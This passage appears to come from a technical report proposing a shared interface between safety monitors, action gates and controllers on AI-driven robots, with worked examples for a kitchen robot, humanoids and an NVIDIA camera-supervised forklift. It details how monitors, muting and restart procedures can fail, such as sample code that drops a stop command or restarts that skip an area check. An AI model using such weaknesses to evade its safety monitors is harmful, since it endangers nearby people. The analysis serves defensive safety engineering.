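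The benchmark excludes scenarios on which the judges disagreed too much, so the remaining 319 make agreement look easier than it would be in a real kitchen. A diagnosis also gives the injury but not its cause, and the gate needs to respond differently to a burn from a pan, from steam or from drain cleaner. A separate part of the benchmark covers the robot's own limits, such as how much it can lift and what temperatures it can tolerate. TensorFlow, which distributes this part, lists its data fields as a picture, a prompt and two sets of boxes around objects, one for those that violate the constraint and one for those that do not. A gate can't work out from these boxes how many metres the robot should keep from an object.

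Parada announced the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. "Unsafe", "impossible" and "uncertain" call for different responses, so a message format should have a separate code for each. If one score covered all three, a robot that can't reach a shelf could trigger the same alarm as one about to hurt someone.

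Models are getting better at applying such labels. In September 2025, the leading models chose the right injury type in over 90% of the written scenarios, but the best reached only 74% when identifying the effect of an action, and all did worse on video. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's figures for its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which scored 97.9% on a test of following safety instructions, against 47.2% for its predecessor, and 93.0% on a test of noticing people within 1 m. A 93.0% score is still too low for a gate that must keep a hot pan 1.0 m from a child. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. A gate should therefore treat the model's labels as unassured, even when they follow a standard vocabulary.

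Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark, *EmbodiSafety*, therefore scores separately whether the model responds in the right mode, identifies the risk and handles it in a way that a robot can carry out. *GuardianBench* (2026) focuses on ordinary instructions that become dangerous only in a particular scene, such as "Turn on the stove" when a toy is lying on it. A vocabulary that attaches hazards to single objects can't express this, because neither the stove nor the toy is the hazard by itself. The message has to name both objects and the action that would make the combination dangerous.

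Makers could probably agree on a short list of injury types, the four grades of severity and a way to refer to the objects and the person involved. Each injury type can include more specific terms, so a gate that has no entry for "steam burn" can treat it as a burn. A gate that receives an unknown code marked "severe" can use its most cautious safe response. An unlimited list would require every gate maker to program responses to hazards that only one supplier's monitor reports.

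### Surprise, comfort and trust

Agreement is weakest on human-centred risks. Kim and colleagues describe perceived safety as subjective, dependent on context and different for each person, and people's expectations change as they get used to a robot. A limit that suits one user today may annoy that user in a month, and it may frighten other people.

Researchers often measure perceived safety with questionnaires after people have met a robot. The widely used Godspeed questionnaire, for instance, has them rate their state on a scale from anxious to relaxed. The kitchen robot can't survey the cook each time it drives past her, so a monitor that sends "comfort 0.4" is sending an estimate of how she would answer. Developers can't calibrate that number, or build a conformal set around it, without collecting real answers from people like her.

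Predictability is easier to turn into data. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a monitor for automated vehicles that considers what other road users may reasonably anticipate from the vehicle, whereas IEEE 2846 considers what they may reasonably do. When the kitchen robot plans to cut in front of the cook instead of passing behind her as usual, a monitor could report that the new route is up to 1.2 m from the one it took on its last 60 trips, that it comes within 0.5 m of her, and that she is facing away. Another maker's gate can interpret these facts and have the robot announce itself or keep to its usual route. The facts don't establish that she would be startled, and some people won't mind.

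A standard should keep such observations in separate fields from any estimate of comfort or trust. The estimate should come with the name of its scale and the group of people on whom the developer tested it, and no gate should relax a physical limit because of it. When people state their wishes, the robot doesn't need an estimate. "Don't drive behind me while I'm at the stove" is a constraint with a person, a place and a condition, and the action gate can enforce it if the robot can recognise the cook. If the robot isn't sure who is at the stove, it can apply the rule to anyone standing there.

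## Defining interventions and settling conflicts between modules

A warning about a hot pan protects people only after a gate turns it into a command to the robot. Makers therefore have to agree on what each command does and what happens when two modules send conflicting commands.

### Seven commands and who may revoke them

An interface could start with the seven commands below. The definitions are a proposal and do not come from a published standard.

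| Command | Effect | Who may revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brings the robot to a declared safe state | The module that sent it, once the danger has passed. After a fault in a safety module, a person who has checked the area |
| Slow down | Keeps every part of the robot below a stated speed | The module that sent it |
| Change the command | Replaces one motor command with a permitted one | Nobody, because it lasts only until the next motor command |
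| Reject the plan | Keeps the plan from starting and returns a reason | Nobody, so the planner has to submit another plan |
| Ask a person | Holds the robot in a safe state until a named person answers | The person asked. No answer counts as a refusal |
| Hand over | Makes another controller or a remote operator the only source of motor commands | The module that ordered it, once the robot is back within its limits |
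| Resume | Lifts one named restriction and leaves the others in force | Any safety module, with a new restriction |

Any safety module may add a restriction, but few may lift one, because an unnecessary slowdown usually delays the robot by only a few seconds, while lifting a restriction too early can injure someone. Safety functions on existing machines already differ in how they reset. *Safety functions overview*, from a mobile robot's manual, describes a robot that stops if it exceeds its speed limit and stays stopped until someone presses its restart button. The function that selects which zone the robot's laser scanners watch runs continuously and needs no reset.

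NVIDIA has published a stricter procedure for faults in its Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a reference design in which cameras mounted in a warehouse supervise the machines there. According to the *Integration Guide*, software that detects a fault in the safety chain puts the machine into a safe state and keeps repeating the command. The machine stays in that state after the fault ends, until an external controller requests its release. The software rejects the request while any fault remains. The *Deployment Guide* tells the operator to check the area before requesting the release, because the software rechecks only its own faults and doesn't check for people nearby.

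The command to slow down needs to specify a speed. One of NVIDIA's examples has a code for "slow down" but describes the result only as a safe speed. If the kitchen robot slows from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s, its stopping distance shrinks from 0.24 m to 0.08 m. If its maker had chosen 0.6 m/s as the safe speed, the robot would need 0.15 m to stop, and a module designed for a stopping distance of 0.08 m would warn too late.

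### Stop categories and robots that have to balance

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0: the machine cuts the power to its motors immediately, and brakes or friction bring it to rest.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power and cuts the power once it is at rest.
- Category 2: the machine brakes under power and keeps the power on afterwards.

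An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The speeding mobile robot makes a category 0 stop, and springs apply its brakes. That works for a low vehicle on wheels. If the kitchen robot made a category 0 stop while holding a pan, its arms could sag, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop the pan. With a category 2 stop, it would keep holding the pan, but only while the motors and their software kept working.

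None of the three stop categories is safe by itself for a robot on two legs, which stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance. When a category 0 stop cuts the power, the joints go limp and the robot collapses. A category 1 stop cuts the power only after the robot has come to rest, but the robot still collapses unless it sits or kneels first. A category 2 stop leaves the motors on, but the robot still has to balance, which it may be unable to do if the balancing software caused the stop.

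A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight at a height *l* above its ankles, with no correction from the motors. A small lean *θ*₀ then grows as

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*T*), with *T* = √(*l*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For *l* = 0.9 m, *T* is about 0.3 s, and a lean of 1° becomes 10° in 0.9 s. In the same model, a robot walking at speed *v* has to put a foot *vT* ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. At 1 m/s that is 0.3 m, so even a well-controlled stop needs free floor in front of the robot.

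One of NVIDIA's two example applications monitors the distance between a person and Agility's humanoid robot, Digit. The system commands normal operation beyond 2 m, a slower speed between 1 and 2 m, and an emergency stop below 1 m. The stop command doesn't include a stop category, which would specify whether and when to cut the power. Digit is about 1.75 m tall, so if its controller cut the power in response, the robot could fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. NVIDIA labels the application a preview and runs it on synthetic camera data, so it doesn't put anyone at risk yet.

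Each robot's maker therefore has to declare the robot's safe states in its module description, including how long it takes to reach them and how much room that requires. For example, a humanoid might declare "kneeling, power off", which takes 3 s and needs 0.8 m of clear floor, and "standing, balancing" as a temporary state for when there is no room to kneel. ISO is drafting a standard for robots that balance, but safety modules need this information whatever it ends up requiring. A module could then request a state by name, and the robot could report when it can't reach that state from its current position.

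### The smallest safe change to a command

Action gates commonly use a control barrier filter to change a command no more than safety requires. The arm filters of Hu and colleagues and of Brunke and colleagues work this way.

The filter uses a safety function *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that has to stay at least *d*ₘᵢₙ away from a person at distance *d*,

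*h* = *d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ

A gate that waited until *h* reached zero would brake too late. The filter instead limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If it always approaches at the fastest allowed rate, *h* shrinks as *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts outside the margin and obeys the condition therefore stays outside.

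When the person stands still, *h* falls exactly as fast as the robot approaches, so the approach speed may be at most *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ). Let **u**₀ be the velocity that the planner or VLA has requested and **n** the direction from the robot to the person. The filter looks for the velocity **u** that

minimises |**u** − **u**₀|² subject to **n**·**u** ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ)

If **u**₀ already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts just the excess approach speed:

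**u** = **u**₀ − [**n**·**u**₀ − *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ)] **n**

Suppose *α* is 2 per second and the person is 1.2 m away. With the 1.0 m keep-out margin for a hot pan, the robot may approach at up to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s. With the 0.3 m margin for a collision, the limit is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 m/s. The kitchen robot drives at no more than 0.8 m/s, so the smaller margin has no effect until the distance falls below 0.7 m.

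The filter does not change the robot's sideways movement. If the robot with the pan drives at 0.8 m/s and the person is 45° off its course, it approaches the person at 0.57 m/s and moves sideways at the same speed. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the robot turns slightly away from the person and continues at 0.69 m/s. A gate that could only slow the robot on its original course would have to reduce its speed to 0.57 m/s to meet the same limit.

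The guarantee depends on the robot following the new velocity. A robot that uses the full allowance has to decelerate at *α* times its speed. With *α* = 2, that is 1.6 m/s² at 0.8 m/s, which is within the kitchen robot's braking limit of 2 m/s². With *α* = 3, it would need 2.4 m/s² and would enter the margin even though the filter's calculation was correct. The installer has to choose an *α* low enough for the robot's brakes, and can widen the margin by 0.08 m to cover the distance the robot travels during its 0.1 s delay.

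A person walking towards the robot at speed *w* uses up part of the allowance, leaving *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ) − *w* for the robot. If a child approaches at 1 m/s from 1.2 m away, the 0.3 m margin still lets the robot drive at 0.8 m/s. The 1.0 m margin gives −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a wall is behind it, no command is permitted, and the filter can't protect the child by itself.

### When cautious modules add up

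Modules can also block a robot when there is no danger. Suppose the kitchen robot, which is 0.5 m wide, wants to go through a doorway of 0.9 m. Its map monitor draws the door frame 0.15 m thicker on each side to allow for errors in the robot's position. The decision gate accepts only routes with another 0.15 m to spare on each side, and the action gate adds 0.15 m of its own. The robot now needs an opening of

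0.5 + 2 × 3 × 0.15 = 1.4 m

and stays outside. With just one of the margins it would need 0.8 m and could drive through.

If all three margins cover the same position error, two of them are unnecessary. If they cover independent errors, such as those of the map, the position estimate and the steering, the installer can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, because such errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction. This gives 0.26 m a side and an opening of 1.02 m, so the robot still wouldn't fit. The installer can combine the margins correctly only if each module reports which error its margin covers.

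Kim and colleagues call their remedy conservatism allocation. As with the hot pan, the decision gate approves a plan unless the action gate reports that it can't keep the required margins. This leaves the caution to the module that can apply it most precisely. At the doorway, the map monitor would send its uncertainty without thickening the door frame, the decision gate would approve the route, and the action gate would apply a single margin. This also helps when the decision gate runs on a slow model, because the action gate can make the robot more careful until the decision arrives.

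The decision gate can only work this way if the report of infeasibility is detailed enough. With only "cannot comply", the gate can't determine whether to look for another route or wait a moment. For the child and the pan, a useful report would state that the wall behind the robot prevents it from keeping the 1.0 m margin, that it can keep 0.7 m at most, and that it will break the margin in 0.4 s. The report should also name the safe state the robot is moving to in the meantime.

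The three margins at the doorway were wasteful, but they let the robot tolerate an error in one module. Conservatism allocation reduces that tolerance. Once the other modules rely on the action gate, its margin has to cover everything, so it should be based on assured data. Kim and colleagues have not measured how much the method improves safety or saves time.

### Choosing between monitors

When no command satisfies every module, something has to determine which one prevails. NASA has developed a method for uncrewed aircraft in which separate monitors watch for hazards such as the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, extend the run-time assurance architecture from one monitor to several:

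1. A monitor that expects the aircraft to cross its boundary sends the type of manoeuvre it needs and the consequence if it does not get control.
2. It calculates the consequence from rules of behaviour that are stored separately and apply to all monitors.
3. A selector, which NASA calls the moral compass, gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
4. A coupler translates the manoeuvre into commands for the particular autopilot.

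Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, explained the design in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). He argued that a single algorithm for all hazards would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system, while several simple monitors remain understandable. He estimated that his team could connect an outside group's weather data and run it in simulation in less than four weeks. The estimate is encouraging for anyone who wants modules from several makers to share an interface, but it comes from the system's own developer.

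In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog ranks a collision in the air as loss of life, a collision with the ground as loss of property, and flying too close to other aircraft as a matter of behaviour. In one of the flight tests, which began in May 2017, the software settled a conflict between following the route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle. A few test flights can't establish how often the method would choose badly.

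Keeping the priority weights outside the monitors matters even more when competing companies supply the monitors. If each supplier could set its own priority, a supplier could always get control by marking every hazard as severe. A robot's monitor should report the kind of injury, the person at risk and the time left, and leave the ranking to the profile for homes or hospitals.

Giving control to a single monitor can still cause avoidable damage. Suppose a child approaches the kitchen robot from the right, and the monitor for burns requests that the pan move left, towards a cabinet with glass doors. Because a burn outranks broken glass, the arm swings into the cabinet, although lifting the pan would have avoided both. A later diagram of NASA's architecture includes manoeuvres that are not viable, sorted by consequence, which could help the selector avoid such choices. On a robot, the control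 barrier filter can handle much of this by combining the limits from all modules and looking for a command that satisfies every one. The ranking would apply only when no such command exists, and the filter would then relax the least serious limit first.

NVIDIA's example for Digit uses a simpler rule, "most conservative wins". The receiving software collects commands for 100 ms. One "stop" outranks any number of "slow down" commands, which outrank "normal". The rule is easy to test, but it assumes that everyone agrees which command is the most cautious, and stopping is not the most cautious choice if the robot is holding a pan over somebody's arm.

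Even this rule is easy to get wrong in software. NVIDIA warns that a harmless event can overwrite a critical one if a program sends a command for each event, and tells integrators to reduce every batch of events to one command. But the sample code after this warning keeps only the last distance event in each batch. If the batch lists a person at 0.8 m and then another at 3 m, the code sends "normal". The receiver can't correct this, because the stop never reaches it. NVIDIA's complete program may handle the case properly, but a robot running a copy of the sample would not stop for the nearer person.

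### How an outside system mutes a forklift

Muting a safety function means suspending it temporarily. Factories have long done this for narrow purposes. For example, Vention's *Muting Safety Module Datasheet* (2026) describes a device that can mute a light curtain to let objects pass through. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when something interrupts them.

NVIDIA's other example application goes further and lets cameras in the building mute an autonomous forklift's own protection. Inside a trailer, as NVIDIA explains, a forklift's sensors may take the cargo and walls for obstacles, so the vehicle crawls or stops. The Halos Outside-In chain works as follows:

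1. Perception software follows people and vehicles through the camera images. It reports events, such as a forklift crossing a virtual line at the trailer's entrance.
2. The Safety AI Monitor checks the cameras. It raises an alert if something blocks a lens, a connection drops or the lighting changes so much that the perception software may no longer be reliable.
3. The Safety Event Integrator combines events from several cameras, discards those that arrive too late and forwards those with enough confidence.
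4. The Safety Decision Maker turns the events into commands. It can run on a part of the chip that is physically isolated from the main processor.
5. An external controller receives the commands and acts on the forklift.

The Safety Decision Maker mutes the forklift's protection when the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the trailer or the restricted area around the entrance, and switches it back on in all other cases. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, which is useful evidence about the design. Each installation still needs its own assessment because integrators write their own decision logic, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)*.

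The count of people is a weak point. The software adds one when a person crosses the line into the trailer and subtracts one when a person comes out. If the cameras miss somebody going in, the count stays at zero while that person is inside, and the system may mute the forklift. A release after a fault also resets the software's internal state. If the reset sets the count to zero while a worker is still in the trailer, the system would treat the trailer as empty.

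The operator's check of the area should prevent this, but the software can skip it. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* explains that the program that receives the commands automatically requests a release when it restarts, and gets one if the fault has cleared. Restarting the Safety Decision Maker discards the safe state, and NVIDIA tells users not to recover from faults that way.

NVIDIA promises in its announcement that the forklift's own protection will come back on when camera conditions degrade. The guides list the failure of all safety-relevant cameras among the faults that force a safe state, but if a single camera is bad, they tell the decision software to discard that camera's events. That is reasonable when a robot needs a positive signal to move, but here the absence of a person permits the muting, so a discarded event could be the only sign that someone has walked in. An integrator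 should cover one camera at a time and check that the muting ends.

### What a standard should require before muting

The module that mutes a function should be at least as reliable as the function it mutes, measured over the whole chain from camera to command. If the forklift's scanner fails to detect one person in 100,000 and the cameras miss one in 1,000, muting the scanner makes missing a person 100 times as likely. The isolated part of NVIDIA's chip is capable of safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four, but that doesn't help if the neural network that feeds it fails to detect someone. The mobile robot is a useful precedent. According to its manual, the function that only selects the scanner's protective zone has performance level d, one level above the function that stops a speeding robot.

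A foundation-model monitor without such evidence should never be able to mute any protection. It may request that protection be restored, since a false request only wastes time. Every safety module should be able to make this request, and the robot should comply without waiting for approval from the module that ordered the muting.

Each muting command should specify one machine, one function and one area, and the machine should confirm all three. NVIDIA designed and validated its trailer application for a single forklift. It warns that if several enter the area, the system may not reliably send its commands to the right one. A forklift among people could then lose its protection because another is alone in a trailer. Where possible, the command should also suspend only part of the function. For example, the forklift could ignore the trailer's side walls but still stop for anything directly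 in front of it. No command should be able to mute the forklift's emergency stop button.

The permission to mute should expire unless the muting module keeps renewing it, and restarting any program in the chain should cancel it. Before muting can begin again, a person or an equally reliable sensor has to confirm that the area is empty, because a counter that has just restarted has no record of who went in before the restart.

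The robot should also log when each muting began and ended, and which module triggered it. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Function Muting* describes industrial controllers that suspend their safety functions while a backup unit synchronises, and then display how long the suspension lasted. On a forklift, such a log would show whether a protection meant to be off for a few minutes per trailer was actually off for most of the shift.

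## Setting deadlines and handling lost or corrupted messages

A stop command must arrive in time to prevent a collision, so every message in the interface needs a deadline. The receiver also needs a fixed response for messages that arrive late, damaged or not at all.

### From sensing to braking

The kitchen robot takes 0.1 s from sensing a person to the start of braking. Its designer might divide that time as follows:

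| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner completes a sweep and detects the person | 40 ms |
| The message reaches the action gate | 10 ms |
| The gate begins its next check | up to 10 ms |
| The gate checks the distance and switches to braking | 10 ms |
| The brakes take hold | 30 ms |

ASTM requires designers to account for all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time to detect that the machine has crossed the trigger threshold and to select, start and switch to a recovery function. It sets no limits in milliseconds, so each designer has to derive them. ASTM also requires a recovery function's output to be available when that function is selected. On the kitchen robot, the gate would keep a braking command ready at all times instead of calculating one in an emergency.

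Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, drew up a stopping-time budget at Siemens for a Unitree G1 humanoid. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. Detection and control take up to 61 ms, the radio link usually 30 to 39 ms, and the robot's receiving software up to 20 ms. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 s to reach a balanced standstill. Their worst-case total of about 1.1 s is consistent with the usual radio delay. However, a message may take up to 192 ms before the system treats the link as lost, which raises the total to 1.27 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.24 m in the extra time. A standard should require designers to include the timeout in the total, because a message that arrives just before the timeout still counts as valid.

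### The protective separation distance

The kitchen robot's stopping distance of 0.24 m is enough only if the person stands still. The protective separation distance also allows for the person's movement. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the usual formula for robots near people, here with slightly different symbols:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

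- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person.
- *t*ᵣ is the reaction time before braking starts, and *t*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop.
- *B* is the braking distance.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

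The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO has since moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, where a mandatory annex covers the separation distance. Anyone seeking certification should work from the annex.

The usual walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices. ISO published the third edition in November 2024, and DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, confirms in *3D detection zone* (2026) that the speed is still 1.6 m/s. ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition, so an installer should check which edition's margins apply. According to COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), 1.6 m/s should be used when the system cannot safely monitor the person's actual speed.

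With all three margins set to zero, the kitchen robot at full speed needs

*S* = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.16 = 1.04 m

If it starts braking only after the vision-language monitor has answered, the reaction time grows by 1.5 s to 1.6 s:

*S* = 1.6 × (1.6 + 0.4) + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.16 = 4.64 m

Every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.24 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

Real installations also need the margins. In DGUV's worked example, a sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm wide needs a separation distance of 973 mm, while one that detects only objects at least 70 mm wide needs 1,450 mm. The coarser sensor can miss an outstretched arm, so the installer has to allow for the arm's full length. The 477 mm difference is as large as the effect of 0.2 s of delay on the kitchen robot. The coarser sensor's margins total 0.97 m and would increase the kitchen robot's separation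 distance from 1.04 m to 2.01 m.

ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover household robots, places open to the public or the movement of robots on mobile platforms, so it doesn't apply to the kitchen robot, which only uses its formula. The assumed speed may also be too low for a home. A child running at 3 m/s raises the distance without margins to 1.74 m. For factories, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) object in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that assuming a constant human speed causes unnecessary stops. They use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance during a stop. The factory system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* recalculates the distance around each part of its arm every 0.1 s, which made production take 11% longer than with no safety stops. A robot that does this has to include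 the 0.1 s between calculations in its reaction time.

### Hazards that can wait for a slow monitor

Driving more slowly hardly makes up for a slow monitor, because the person keeps walking at the same speed. The table gives the kitchen robot's separation distance without margins:

| Robot's speed | Braking after 0.1 s | Braking after 1.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 1.04 m | 4.64 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.56 m | 3.56 m |
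| 0.2 m/s | 0.35 m | 3.05 m |

Even 4.64 m is optimistic, because it assumes that the monitor's camera takes its picture just as the person appears. If the person appears just after a picture is taken, and the monitor must finish processing it before taking another, the answer comes after 3 s and the distance rises to 8.24 m, which is longer than most kitchens. The robot must therefore never depend on this monitor for protection against anything that changes within a second or two, including approaching people and hands near the gripper.

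The monitor's module description gives a worst-case latency of 2.5 s, so up to 5 s can pass between a change in the scene and the answer, and the robot then still has to reach a safe state. The monitor is fast enough, though not necessarily reliable enough, for hazards that take longer than this to develop, such as a pot that will boil over in two minutes. It is also fast enough for hazards the robot would create itself, such as by putting a toy on the stove, because the robot can postpone the action until the monitor answers.

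While it waits for the monitor's result, the action gate should keep enforcing the separation distance with data from the laser scanner. It should also treat anything the monitor has not yet checked as hazardous. For example, it could treat every pan the robot lifts from the stove as hot and keep it 1.0 m from people until the monitor reports otherwise. Irreversible actions, such as pouring, have to wait for the result. If none arrives within 2.5 s, the gate treats the result as "unknown", and the robot sets the pan down in a clear place and asks a person.

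The gate stops waiting at the declared limit, so the robot's response no longer depends on whether the supplier measured the monitor's longest delay correctly.

### Checking action chunks as they run

If the gate checks a one-second VLA chunk only at the start, the kitchen robot can travel 0.8 m unchecked, while a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 m. The gate therefore has to keep checking while the chunk runs. The initial check is still useful because it can keep the robot from starting a chunk that leads into a wall.

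The actions at the end of a chunk are also based on old information. If the VLA takes 0.24 s to produce a chunk, as π0.5 did on the computer used by Park and colleagues, the last action relies on an image more than 1.2 s old. Each action therefore needs its own scheduled execution time. When a chunk arrives late, the gate should discard the actions whose time has passed, because rushing through them to catch up would make the robot move faster than the chunk specifies.

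The interface also has to specify what happens when the next chunk doesn't arrive. If the controller repeats the last velocity for half a second, the robot moves another 0.4 m with no current instruction. The gate should instead begin a controlled stop as soon as the last valid action ends.

### Timestamps, expiry and heartbeats

Every safety message should include:

- the time of the oldest sensor reading behind it
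- the time at which it expires
- a running number, so that the receiver notices gaps and repeats
- the sender's identity

The time a message was sent is not enough to determine how old its underlying data is. A monitor's answer may be a millisecond old when it is sent but based on an image taken 1.5 s earlier. ASTM's input manager has to attach the latency to all data it passes on, along with the update rate, accuracy and precision.

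The expiry time depends on how fast the information changes. If the gate allows for a person moving 0.2 m since the last measurement and assumes a speed of 1.6 m/s, a position expires after 0.125 s. A report that a pan is hot can remain valid for minutes. After it expires, the gate should still treat the pan as hot, because the lack of a new message doesn't mean the pan has cooled. Permissions should lapse when they expire, but restrictions should stay in force until a valid message or a person lifts them.

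Timestamps from different computers can be compared only if their clocks agree. If the scanner's clock runs 0.3 s ahead of the gate's, every position looks 0.3 s newer than it is. At full speed, this uses up 0.72 m of the separation distance without any warning.

A heartbeat is a short message that a module sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A longer timeout at the receiver causes fewer false alarms but delays the response to a real failure. Suppose the scanner sends 100 heartbeats a second and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. A gate that stops the robot after one missing heartbeat will cause a false stop about every 10 s. If the gate waits for two missing heartbeats in a row, a false stop occurs about every 2.8 hours, and if it waits for three, about every 116 days. Waiting for three takes up to 30 ms and adds 7 cm to the separation distance. Wireless networks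 tend to lose messages in bursts, so false stops there will be more frequent than calculated here.

The heartbeat has to come from the code that does the safety work, because a separate routine can keep sending it after the model has frozen. If the heartbeat includes the timestamp of the last image the model finished processing, it also reveals when a monitor keeps analysing the same image.

A module that keeps dropping out and coming back could make the robot stop and start repeatedly. ASTM recommends preventing such frequent switching. For instance, the gate could require five seconds of uninterrupted heartbeats before it allows full speed again.

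### When a module is silent, late or wrong

A connection fails closed if the robot may not proceed without a valid message, and fails open if the robot carries on without it. Failing closed seems safer, but if every connection did so, a crash in any optional monitor would stop the robot. The table proposes a choice for each connection:

| Connection | Without a valid message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
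| Perception to monitor | Closed. The monitor reports "unknown" | An empty object list would look like an empty room |
| Plan to decision gate, and the gate's approval | Closed. The plan does not start | Waiting usually costs only time |
| Commands to action gate | Closed. The gate brings the robot to a safe state | The last command soon becomes outdated |
| Action gate to motors | Closed. The motor controllers carry out a stored stop | No other part can still stop the robot |
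| Assured monitor to gates | Closed for every task that needs it | The robot has left the conditions its safety case covers |
| Unproven monitor to gates | Open, with tighter limits | The trusted parts must cope without it anyway |
| Gates to planner | Open. The rejection stays in force | The planner loses only the explanation |

Ding and colleagues tested failing closed on their humanoid by cutting its connection in four ways, such as disconnecting an antenna or stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that falls in 10% of such stops would have a 28% chance of completing 12 trials without a fall.

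How a receiver should handle a late message depends on the message's content. NVIDIA's software discards every late event, which is right for a message that the area is clear. But if a late message reports that a person has entered, the receiver should use it to add a restriction until newer data show where the person is.

Wrong messages are the hardest to handle. The receiver can discard impossible values and count them as missing, but if a monitor reports "no hazard" in the correct format while a child reaches for the stove, only an independent sensor or a second monitor can reveal the error, because the message itself looks valid. ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the trusted parts, so even the action gate needs a way to detect when it stops working.

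### Safety data over an untrusted network

Certifying every cable, switch and radio between two modules would be expensive, and the certificate could lapse whenever somebody replaced one. The black channel principle avoids this by treating the network as untrusted. The sender and receiver add their own protection to each message, and only this protection needs a safety assessment. Factories use several such protocols, including PROFIsafe, Safety over EtherCAT and OPC UA Safety.

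The OPC Foundation designed OPC UA Safety for functions up to the highest safety integrity level. When the kitchen robot's action gate needs a distance from the laser scanner, the exchange works like this:

1. The gate sends a request with a new number and starts a timer.
2. The scanner returns the distance with the same number, its own identifiers and a checksum, a value calculated from the content of the message.
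3. The gate checks the number and the identifiers, recalculates the checksum and confirms that the timer has not run out.
4. If a check fails, the gate discards the message and may ask again. If errors become too frequent, the protocol gives the gate's program a fail-safe substitute value instead of a measurement.

Because the gate times the whole exchange with its own clock, the two devices don't need synchronised clocks. The checks cover these errors:

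| Error | Example | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference turns 0.9 m into 2.9 m | Checksum |
| Repetition | An old distance arrives again | Number, timeout |
| Wrong order | Two distances change places | Number |
| Loss | A distance never arrives | Number, timeout |
| Delay | A distance arrives after the timer has run out | Timeout |
| Insertion | An extra message appears | Number |
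| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Number, identifiers, checksum |
| Wrong address | The rear scanner's distance reaches the front gate | Identifiers |

Makers have to choose the substitute value carefully, because a distance of 0 m makes the gate stop the robot, but a risk of 0 would let the robot carry on. The protocol also allows a separate validity flag for each value in a message, so a module could mark its temperature reading as bad while the gate continues to use its distance reading.

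Safety over EtherCAT also uses addresses, checksums and timeouts. According to Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, a device that times out enters a safe state, and the safety controller has to re-establish the connection. Bednarczyk and Doisy (2026) presented the protocol to ROS developers in June as a way to send safety data and ordinary data over the same cable.

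These protocols assume that the devices at both ends are trustworthy. The OPC Foundation intends its protocol only for safety devices and wants makers to discuss exceptions with an official assessment body. Ding and colleagues ran the robot's end of PROFIsafe on the humanoid's ordinary computer, so, as they acknowledge, that part has no safety rating. Similarly, sending a foundation-model monitor's messages over a safety protocol would show that they arrived intact, but would give no assurance that the warnings were correct.

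### What ROS 2 provides

ROS 2 usually carries its messages with DDS, a standard for exchanging data between programs. Developers can set the longest permitted gap between messages (deadline), how long a message remains valid (lifespan) and how the system decides whether a sender is still active (liveliness). These settings meet many of the interface's needs, but lifespan is measured from publication, so an answer based on a 1.5 s old picture is treated as new when it is published. Under some liveliness settings, a program can also count as active after its hazard output has frozen.

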